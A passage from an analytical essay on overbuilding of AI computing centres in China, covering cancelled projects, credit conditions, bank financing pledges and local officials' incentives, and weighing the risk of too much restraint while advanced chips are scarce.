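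Those figures don't show that cities ignored every warning, because much of the new computing belongs to private platforms with real customers. Public tenders seem to have grown far more slowly than AI computing as a whole, which could mean restraint had some effect on public projects. It could also mean the platforms sped up, or that they buy most of their equipment without public tenders.

Some projects have stopped. In September 2026, Nongshang Environment, a landscaping company that had moved into computing, cancelled a project of up to 83.7 million yuan in Guangzhou, although it had already leased the building until 2035. *因为“钱没到位”，300536叫停拟投8369万元智算基建项目* (黄, 2026) reports that bank financing had fallen through after changes in credit policy and approval requirements, and that the shareholders had not put in their money on time. In January, Chengdi Xiangjiang gave up work on two buildings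 at a China Mobile computing centre in Yangzhou after the commercial terms changed, losing about 1.09 billion yuan of expected revenue.

Neither company blamed the rules on siting or fair competition. 黄 sees the cancellations as part of a wider cooling caused by tighter credit. That may be too strong, since large contracts have grown and a bank had good reason to be wary of Nongshang, which had lost money for three years in a row. But lenders in Guangzhou stopped a weak project before anyone bought the machines, which is what approval rules are supposed to do.

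Some borrowers still have easy access to credit. In September, Bank of China and its partners promised at least 300 billion yuan of finance to computing companies by 2030, including support for at least 100 key AI computing centres, according to Economic Information Daily. This could move money from bad projects to good ones if the bank checks each centre's customers, but if it treats the word "key" as a government guarantee, it will repeat the mistake that lenders made with financing vehicles.

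Beijing's clearest intervention in individual projects has been the November 2025 ban on foreign AI chips, which set an exact cut-off for state-funded data centres already under construction. No equally precise rule applies to centres that lack customers. The 2016 steel cuts set tonnages that Beijing could check, whereas the main numbers for AI, such as 9,800 EFLOPS of computing capacity by 2030, all encourage cities to build more.

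Beijing could correct this weakness. Since 2013, officials have improved their chances of promotion by carrying out central policies, so they would probably take restraint seriously if their superiors measured it. For example, a city leader could lose credit for a data centre still mostly unrented after two years, even after moving to another post. The NDRC has promised to reform how it evaluates local governments, which could restrain building more than another warning would.

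### The danger of too much restraint

The opposite objection is that Beijing should not slow building while China is short of advanced computing. A refused project might have served a company that is now turning customers away. Planners can also be wrong about which places will succeed, and could easily have rejected the busy computing centre at Lichuan.

This is a good argument against a general freeze, but a weaker one against limits on small centres. While advanced chips are scarce, a county that buys 1,000 good accelerators may leave a large cluster elsewhere waiting for them. Refusing the county could therefore give the country more useful computing from the same number of chips. Schaefer similarly argues that the scattered data centres run by government agencies and state firms compete for scarce chips with the big cloud companies, which can usually keep the chips busier.

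The plan encourages these organisations to move to public cloud services. Schaefer cites CAICT figures that put China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Moving more work to Alibaba or Huawei would probably make better use of the country's chips, but it would also take customers from some local centres. Unless Beijing let those centres close, cities would end up paying for even more idle machines.
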